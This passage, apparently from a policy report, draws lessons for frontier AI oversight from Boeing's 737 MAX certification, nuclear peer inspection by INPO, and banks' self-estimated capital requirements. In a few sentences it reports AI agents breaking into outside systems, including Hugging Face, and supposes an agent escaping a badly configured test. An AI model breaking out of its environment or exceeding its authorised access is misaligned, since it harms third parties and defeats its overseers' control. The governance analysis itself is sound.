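At first, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The House committee found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or repeat its analysis of possible failures after this change. The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly,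 or how the test pilot had performed in 2012. The earlier assessment no longer covered everything MCAS could do, and the same problem arises when an AI model gains new tools after its safety test.

### What the FAA was not told

Boeing's managers approved the redesign at about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016. A little over three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

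Boeing had a strong financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorised representative agreed.

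Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly mentioned the system to regulators and described it as new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in test flights. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the system's wider range, but its certification engineers did not. The Columbian reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not know the system had been made more powerful when he recommended handing oversight of it to Boeing. The FAA never received a Boeing analysis that rated a sensor failure as potentially catastrophic but too unlikely to matter.

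The FAA's own offices share the blame because they did not pass on what they knew. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general also found weaknesses in the agency's certification guidance and processes. Boeing presented MCAS as a modest addition, so the FAA gave it little attention and then delegated it. The agency had planned to keep the main safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it passed one to Boeing in December 2016 and another in January 2017. By then Boeing was responsible for 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans, up from 28 of 87 in 2013.

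Some of Boeing's representatives did see the danger. One asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable if a single sensor failed. After a test flight in June 2016, someone raised another concern about faulty sensor data and was wrongly told that MCAS would shut down immediately. The committee found no sign that anyone took these concerns to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond but did not report it, and no rule clearly required them to.

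Boeing's engineers noticed a weakness that the regulator had missed, which partly supports the case for delegation. But the people they told also worked for Boeing, which was trying to keep to a schedule.

### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

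Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, but their first notices did not mention MCAS. Boeing and the FAA also let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Again, one sensor had failed and MCAS had activated repeatedly. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

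Investigators also found fault with Lion Air's maintenance, and some commentators blamed the pilots. But the Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight. Airlines will always have some bad sensors and some tired crews, and certification is supposed to account for both.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report and called the FAA's conduct regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general used milder language but agreed on the main weakness, that Boeing's system did not make its representatives independent enough. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process let an unsafe design through, so enforcing it more strictly would not have been enough. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on adding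 new technology to old models.

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crisis at more than $18 billion. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator re-tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### The reform law and the first settlement

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company representative, let the representatives contact the agency directly, and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. For the most critical features, the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it can delegate anything.

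Boeing still pays the representatives. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that the company had reorganised their unit to reduce interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and the order of layoffs. Congress has also softened the law, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 if they lacked a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Congress exempted two further versions of the MAX that were going to miss the deadline.

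In a separate case over the crashes, the Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA officials who decided on pilot training. It agreed to drop the charge if Boeing complied with a three-year agreement, which required the company to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount prosecutors calculated that Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Becker's formula, a fine equal to the gain does not deter even if punishment is certain. The grounding cost Boeing more than 70 times as much as the fine. In 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecuted.

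### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 14,800 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra exit. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the plug in September 2023 to repair rivets but had not filled in the required record, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. Michigan Public (2025) reports that any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout and that investigators never learned who closed the plug.

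The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) blames the blowout on Boeing's management of its factory workers. It also finds that the FAA failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with removing parts. When the blowout happened in 2024, Boeing's safety management system, a formal programme for finding and reducing risks before they cause an accident, was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight. The NTSB judged it inadequate. The FAA made such programmes compulsory for manufacturers later that year.

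This failure shows that Boeing could neglect written procedures five years after the crashes. The FAA was issuing the final certificate for every new MAX, but an inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot see bolts behind a cabin wall. Because the failure was in manufacturing, it does not show that the 2020 reforms to design approval had failed.

The FAA reacted faster than in 2019. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day and soon limited production of the MAX to 38 a month. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. A single 737 MAX sells for many times that, so the production limit was a much heavier sanction. The limit was still in force in September 2025, according to Virginia Business' *FAA restores Boeing’s self-certification for 737 Max, 787* (2025). The FAA raised it to 42 a month in October.

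The blowout also revived the criminal case. In May 2024, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken its agreement by failing to build an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the deal. In 2025, prosecutors settled for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the charge at their request that November, so Boeing was never convicted.

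### Boeing regains its authority

Boeing kept some of its delegated powers throughout. After the crashes, the FAA took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft and inspected each one itself. In 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787 because of manufacturing defects. It tried to return this authority in August 2023, but the door-plug accident ended the attempt. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general later found that the decision to return it had no objective criteria behind it and, for the 787, rested on three inspections.

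The FAA was more careful in its second attempt. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" from both (FAA, 2026). Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA still inspects and audits production. The FAA had renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025.

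Alternation gives a fair comparison, as it did with bank examiners. But Boeing knew that its authority depended on the result, so its inspectors had a strong reason to be strict during the trial. The comparison will be more informative if the FAA repeats it without warning. It is uncertain whether the agency can spot a decline. In October 2024, before the trial began, an inspector general's audit found weaknesses in how the FAA identified and resolved Boeing's production problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

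### Reporting mistakes without fear

Aviation also offers the best evidence that voluntary cooperation can improve safety. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

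The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the reports the following year. It has aviation experts but no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

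Airlines have since added their own programmes. In one, a committee of airline, union and FAA representatives reviews employees' reports. In another, airlines analyse recordings from routine flights, which can reveal a risky landing that nobody reported.

Disclosure can also become a way of avoiding the rules. In 2007, Southwest told the FAA that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted this as a voluntary disclosure and let the airline keep flying the planes until it had done the checks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

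Reports also don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there on more than 15,000 recorded occasions in about three years, a pattern the FAA could have seen before the collision.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

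After two crashes killed 340 people in 1996, a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to pursue that goal. Its members study past accidents and near misses, estimate how much risk each possible remedy would remove, and voluntarily commit to the best ones.

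CAST reports that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, but it credits new aircraft, new regulations and other activities as well as its own work. Flying had been getting safer for decades before 1997. Some of the most valuable equipment also became compulsory, including systems that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, which the FAA required on airliners by 2005. There was no comparable group of American airlines outside CAST's programme, so nobody can say how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

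The record after 2008 is impressive too. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in an accident on an American airline, in roughly 90 million flights. But fatality figures depend on a few accidents, and the loss of one full airliner would have raised that total from one to well over a hundred. The figure also covers only American airlines, so it excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The FAA's acting head was still citing the record in May 2019, two months after the second crash. The House committee thinks past success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

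The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) probably deserves a substantial share of the credit for safer air travel, since it let experts from rival companies compare evidence and choose remedies together. But it mainly improved how airlines fly and maintain aircraft, so its success is weak evidence for letting a manufacturer approve its own design.

### Which of these conditions AI has

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups can help make frontier AI safer by using the companies' own expertise. It draws on aviation and nuclear power, where it describes such groups as key to better safety. How far the aviation example applies to AI depends on what made airlines cooperate.

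An airline cannot hide a crash, and a crash makes passengers afraid of flying in general, so every airline benefits when a rival avoids an accident. AI developers also share an interest in public trust, but they can keep many failures private.

The NTSB is independent of the FAA and the industry. Manufacturers supply experts to its investigations, but the board controls the flight recorders and publishes its own conclusions, even when they embarrass the FAA. AI has no such body, so OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their own break-ins first, and METR depends on developers for access. The closest equivalent would be a public board with a right to the full transcripts and a reliable way to detect falsified logs.

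Confidential reporting would be easier to copy. An engineer at one developer who saw an agent escape through a badly configured test could tell a neutral body, which could warn other developers within days. That body would need technical staff but no enforcement powers. Any immunity should be limited to the person reporting, as it is for pilots. If it also covered the company, a developer could report an incident to protect itself from a lawsuit like California's.

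Airlines also fly the same aircraft model for decades, so a lesson from one accident remains useful for years. AI developers replace their models within months, although a lesson about isolating test environments or monitoring agents would still apply to later models.

Delegated certification would be riskier for AI than for aviation. A regulator with few specialists might be tempted to rely on developers' internal safety teams, as the FAA relies on Boeing's representatives. The 2020 law limits delegation where a critical feature is new, and a frontier model's new abilities are what a regulator most needs to examine. Regulators would also lack anything like the decades of flight data that the FAA uses to judge which checks are routine.

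Finally, voluntary cooperation in aviation takes place under regulators that can ground an aircraft, and no single government controls that power. When the FAA hesitated in March 2019, other countries banned the MAX from their airspace, and the United States followed within three days. The European Commission's power to keep an AI model off the EU market is weaker, because the developer could still use the model internally.

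## Nuclear power: operators that inspect one another

American nuclear operators cooperate more closely than airlines do. Their employees inspect and grade each other's plants, then report the grades to the chief executives responsible for those plants.

The arrangement grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. As with the TWA crash, an earlier near miss could have served as a warning. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody told the crew at Three Mile Island about it.

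### Why one accident threatened every plant

The accident hurt companies that had no part in it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had the owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes, and it issued no new operating licences for almost a year. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a speech in which Walter McCarthy of Detroit Edison warned his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Utilities could generate electricity from other fuels, so the public could give up nuclear power altogether.

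Before the end of 1979, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for the whole industry and check that each utility met them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe what followed. It calls safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterward.

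When an accident at one plant would hurt every utility, the utilities have a reason to police one another. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 20 utilities $1 billion, and a $50 million precaution at one plant would cut the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The precaution saves the plant's owner $10 million in expected losses, so the owner won't pay for it. But it saves the 20 utilities $200 million in total, so the other 19 have a good reason to make the owner pay. They still need a way to find out that the precaution is missing and a way to put pressure on the owner.

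### From the site visit to the insurer

INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, published in May 2026. Its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from members' dues. Utilities lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and they expected to supply another 650 people for short visits in 2025.

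An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. A full review takes 18 to 25 experts. They study the plant's data beforehand and watch its staff during a busy period, such as a refuelling shutdown. On site they observe work in every department and put the control-room crew through simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are often stricter than the law.

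The team writes down each shortcoming and its causes, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It presents the results to the utility's chief executive in person. At that meeting the team can also share impressions it can't yet prove, for example that managers seem reluctant to correct their staff.

At a closed session of INPO's yearly conference, the chief executives together see their plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive could dismiss a government inspector's criticism as bureaucracy, but will find it harder to explain a low rank to people who run the same kind of plant.

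INPO also gives its evaluation reports to the plant owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and poor grades increase what members pay. The NRC requires owners to insure their plants against damage, and Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The shared accident charge under the Price-Anderson Act gives owners another financial interest in each other's conduct.

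If a company still resists, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, but it cannot close a plant. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure the NRC finds out, although it gives the owner a chance to report first.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential because it believes plant workers would otherwise stop speaking frankly. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them for competitive advantage, and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. People who live near a plant therefore cannot learn whether its peers have given it a 5, the lowest rating.

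### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, did resist. The history is unusually well documented because the company's president, Austin, sent the NRC a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, with the evidence attached (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining and that its managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to repeat the warning after operators mishandled the reactor's control rods. The grade improved to 4 that autumn. The NRC was also worried, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November.

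Late in 1986 the company placed six General Electric engineers on the operating shifts to make the operators behave more professionally. The engineers complained to the company's managers without success, then told the NRC that operators were sleeping on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. The agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988).

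People later interviewed by the company itself described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The company's chief operating officer agreed to show this material to INPO only after a long argument with Pate. INPO graded the plant 5 again in September 1987. When its team presented further criticism in October, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, why they were raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

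In January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the company's board, calling the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blaming senior management for it. Pate also asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

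INPO had identified the problem 27 months before the shutdown, which is evidence that peer inspection can detect trouble. But two years of private pressure did not correct it. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant and the closure was costing it money. The shutdown cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That figure includes the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

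INPO still contributed something the shutdown order could not, by telling the board that the fault lay at headquarters while the executives were blaming the operators.

### What improved, and how much credit INPO deserves

By INPO's figures, a typical American reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in the early 1980s. Thirty years later, most reactors went a year without one such shutdown. Taylor and Wolak report that the average capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant delivers, rose from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010.

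Outsiders cannot check all of INPO's claims. INPO aims to halve by 2030 the number of "consequential events", which it regards as precursors to more serious ones. In an account dated January 2025, it wrote that this was proving "challenging", and that unexpected shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024. A year later, INPO's Jeff Place told Gallier (2026) in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, that the industry had beaten its target for these events every year. Both statements may be true, but the data needed to check them belong to INPO's members.

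INPO's influence is also hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1979. The NRC wrote more rules and enforced them more strictly. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer federal reviews before opening went on to report fewer safety events, even after allowing for many other differences. This suggests that public scrutiny helped, although reviewers may have spent longer on plants that differed in ways the study could not measure. The industry's own lobby group, NEI, gives the NRC part of the credit in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* because the agency concentrated its rules on the largest risks.

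Operators also gained experience and replaced unreliable equipment, and some of the worst plants closed. A fair test of INPO would compare its members with similar plants outside it, but every American operator has belonged from the start.

### Plants sold into competitive markets

Electricity deregulation gave researchers a better chance to measure the effect of competition. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the country's reactors and could generally pass their costs on to customers. Then many states opened their electricity markets, and the utilities sold 48 of 103 reactors to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Critics feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

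Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't. Suppose fires fell from ten a year to six at the first group and from ten to eight at the second. The first group would likely have had two fewer fires even without the sale, so only the other two are attributed to it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes that affect all plants alike, such as a new federal rule.

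Safety at the reactors that were sold did not get worse and probably improved. They had fewer fires, fewer sudden changes in power and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the reactors also produced considerably more electricity after the sale, which one might expect to cause more accidents.

Hausman thinks the owners took more care because a shut plant earns nothing. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Hausman stresses that this incentive depends on a regulator that can close unsafe plants. It may also disappear when a plant is about to close for good. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, for which the owners would pay only part of the cost.

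Competition therefore helped when faults that endangered the public also interrupted sales. This is seldom the case for AI developers. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the incident did not interrupt OpenAI's business for even a day.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

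The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had missed or explained away several signs. Air filters that normally lasted for weeks clogged with rust within a day or two, and photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured deposits running down the lid. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors, some of whom were based at the plant, found the hole.

In autumn 2001, NRC staff were alarmed by cracked nozzles at similar reactors and drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by 31 December. FirstEnergy objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company money had played a large part in that decision.

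FirstEnergy spent two years and roughly $600 million getting the plant running again. In 2003 INPO began sending specialists to plants to look for this type of leak and corrosion, and it has since widened the programme to other kinds of decay.

This failure weakens the evidence from INPO's performance record. Davis-Besse produced electricity reliably while the acid ate into its reactor, so its output and low number of shutdowns did not reveal the danger. Peers also tend to share assumptions. Many engineers in the industry believed that boric acid on a hot reactor lid would dry out and do little harm, and visiting engineers from other plants were unlikely to question this.

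### Collusion before Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off power to its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

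The commission found that the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami above the plant's ground level could cut off all power there, but the regulator did not make TEPCO act. It also found that in 1993, when a government safety commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure, that body asked the operators to write the explanation of why this was unnecessary, and that the main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

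This is a strong case of capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Plants clearly needed protection against a known danger, but the regulators gave up on requiring it, and the record shows that the operators pressed them to do so.

Japan's operators also stood to suffer for one another's failures, and by May 2012 none of the country's reactors was running. The threat of a common loss had not made them police TEPCO, even though TEPCO belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that arranges peer reviews. The operators also shared an interest in denying the danger. New safeguards would have interrupted production and, by implying that existing plants were unsafe, helped local people who were suing to close them. A shared fate can encourage companies to correct a careless member or to keep quiet together, and a strong regulator makes keeping quiet much riskier.

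### A less independent NRC

The American regulator, the NRC, has lost some of its independence since 2025. In February 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC and other independent agencies to submit important new rules to the White House for review. In May he told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term had years left.

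AI's demand for electricity is one source of the pressure. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that AI companies' plans to draw five to fifty more gigawatts from nuclear power by 2028 are undermining nuclear regulation.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC is moving staff from oversight to licensing and plans fewer inspections. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and says that INPO's process is far more intrusive than the NRC's. But at Peach Bottom, INPO's warnings had little effect until the NRC acted. If the NRC inspects less because it relies on INPO, companies that ignore INPO will have less to fear.

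Some new companies have not joined INPO. Of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Camacho found that only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join within the year. Most newcomers are years from producing electricity, so they may well join later, when they need insurance. But an accident at one of their reactors would also damage the established operators, who have no authority over the newcomers.

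### Would an accident at one AI developer hurt the rest?

Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the reputation of the whole AI industry, and considers preventing one a collective action problem. The break-ins of 2026 only partly support this. Companies became warier of AI agents in general, but demand for AI kept growing. Governments have also dealt with developers one at a time. Washington restricted Anthropic's models in June, and California sued only OpenAI.

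A much worse accident could bring restrictions on every frontier developer, but even then governments might hesitate to close an industry they consider vital to the economy and national security. In this respect AI developers increasingly resemble banks more than nuclear plants. Taylor and Wolak argue that the belief that banks are essential limits the damage one bank's failure does to the others.

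Rivalry weakens the argument further. In the example, each of the 20 utilities lost $1 billion from an accident anywhere. If an AI developer also expected to win $1 billion of business from the rival that had the accident, the gain would cancel its loss, so it would have no financial reason to care how the rival behaved. In the 1980s, utilities mostly served separate areas and could not take each other's customers. Regulated prices also limited what a utility could earn by taking risks, whereas an AI developer that releases a model early may gain a large part of the market.

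After Three Mile Island, the utilities also agreed on what kind of accident they had to prevent, while AI developers have no such agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists disagreement about the risks among critics' objections to nuclear comparisons.

### Sharing secrets and expelling members

INPO's members must report the most urgent events to it within six working days, and it shares the lessons with the other members. Members kept reporting after many of them began to compete, so competition alone does not necessarily end cooperation. But electricity is the same whoever makes it, and an operator that describes a faulty pump reveals little that a competitor could use. Companies with new reactor designs are more guarded. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements so that it could talk to them at all.

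After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission urged oil companies to create their own version of INPO, because the reputation of the whole industry depended on its worst members. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* supported the idea but predicted that companies would worry about their proprietary information. In 2011 the industry set up a safety centre within its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had wanted a body independent of it.

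AI developers could share some lessons quite safely, since a warning about a badly configured test reveals almost nothing about how a developer trains its models. A full inspection would be riskier, because engineers from a competing company would see unreleased models, training methods and security weaknesses, and they could not forget these when they went back to work. Permanent staff or retired engineers would be safer inspectors, though their knowledge would soon go out of date in such a fast-changing field.

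INPO's ability to discipline its members would be the hardest part to copy. A utility that lost its INPO membership would risk losing its insurance and attracting the NRC's attention, and it cannot run a plant without a federal licence. An American AI developer needs neither a licence nor insurance. The Frontier Model Forum, one of the two AI consortia that Simpson and colleagues discuss, could expel a member, but the company could go on training and selling models.

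Large customers or cloud providers could refuse to deal with an expelled developer, but they would be giving up good business, and the biggest cloud providers are AI developers or investors in them. Congress could instead require frontier developers to belong to an approved inspection body. Expulsion would then put a developer out of business, so its rivals should not make that decision alone. INPO has a partial solution to this problem in its accreditation of training programmes, which it carries out on terms the NRC accepts. A panel of five makes each accreditation decision, and three of its members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

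## Banking: firms that measure their own risk

Unlike nuclear operators, which grade one another's plants, the largest banks estimate the risk of their own loans. Regulators use those estimates to set how much capital each bank must have to absorb losses.

A bank's capital is its cushion against losses. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from its shareholders. The €8 million is its capital. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are safe. If they fail to repay €10 million, the bank can't pay everyone it owes, and the state may have to rescue it.

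Shareholders usually prefer banks to hold less capital. A profit of €1 million is a 12.5 percent return on €8 million of capital but a 25 percent return on €4 million. Depositors rarely object, because deposit insurance protects them. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital.

### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agreed on international minimum standards in 1988. Each type of asset had a fixed risk weight, and a bank needed

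capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Ordinary company loans had a risk weight of 100 percent, so €100 million of them required €8 million of capital, however risky the borrowers were. A bank could earn more by lending to riskier companies, which paid higher interest, without having to hold extra capital.

A second agreement, Basel II, tried to correct this. From 2007, large European banks could calculate risk weights from their own estimates, above all the probability that a borrower would default within a year. Regulators hoped that banks would hold more capital against riskier loans and get better at measuring risk. The Basel Committee wrote the formula that turns estimates into risk weights, and national supervisors had to approve each bank's models. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

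Suppose a bank has €100 million of unsecured loans and estimates that each borrower has a 0.38 percent chance of default. The formula calculates the bank's losses in a year so bad that it should occur once in a thousand years. In that year, about 8.3 percent of such borrowers default and the bank loses 45 percent of what each defaulter owes. Subtracting an average year's losses leaves about €3.6 million. Adjustments for the length of the loans and a general scaling factor raise the required capital to €5.19 million.

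If the true probability is 0.54 percent, the bank should hold €6.09 million of capital. The low estimate lets it hold €900,000 less, or make €117 million of these loans with capital that should support only €100 million.

### What happened to German loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks took advantage of this. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 adopted the new approach, and these accounted for about half the loans. Each bank moved its loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years it had some loans under each approach. It estimated default probabilities for both groups, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the loans it had moved.

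| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Under the banks' models | Still under the standard formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% and 3.0% | 1.9% and 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Every year, the banks underestimated defaults on the loans where a low estimate let them hold less capital. Their predictions for the other loans were accurate in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. The financial crisis can't easily explain the difference, since it affected both groups of loans.

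The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrowers, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year. A company has the same chance of default whichever bank estimates it, but the estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when the bank's capital requirement depended on them.

The banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, even when lending to the same company in the same year. This suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. The evidence on interest rates covers far fewer loans, because the researchers had to work out the rates from repayment patterns and company accounts.

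The errors were also largest for the borrowers who looked safest. Under the formula, a small cut in the estimated probability of default saves the most capital for these borrowers. In the safest-looking quarter of the loans, banks predicted that 0.06 percent would default, and 0.53 percent did. For each €100 of unsecured lending in that group, they needed €1.90 of capital when they should have needed €6.10. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than better-capitalised banks did. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital the banks needed for their unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

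Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. They underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. This may be because staff left out unfavourable impressions that a supervisor could not check, such as doubts about a company's managers. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate the risk of each one, so a supervisor who tests only the ranking will miss the problem.

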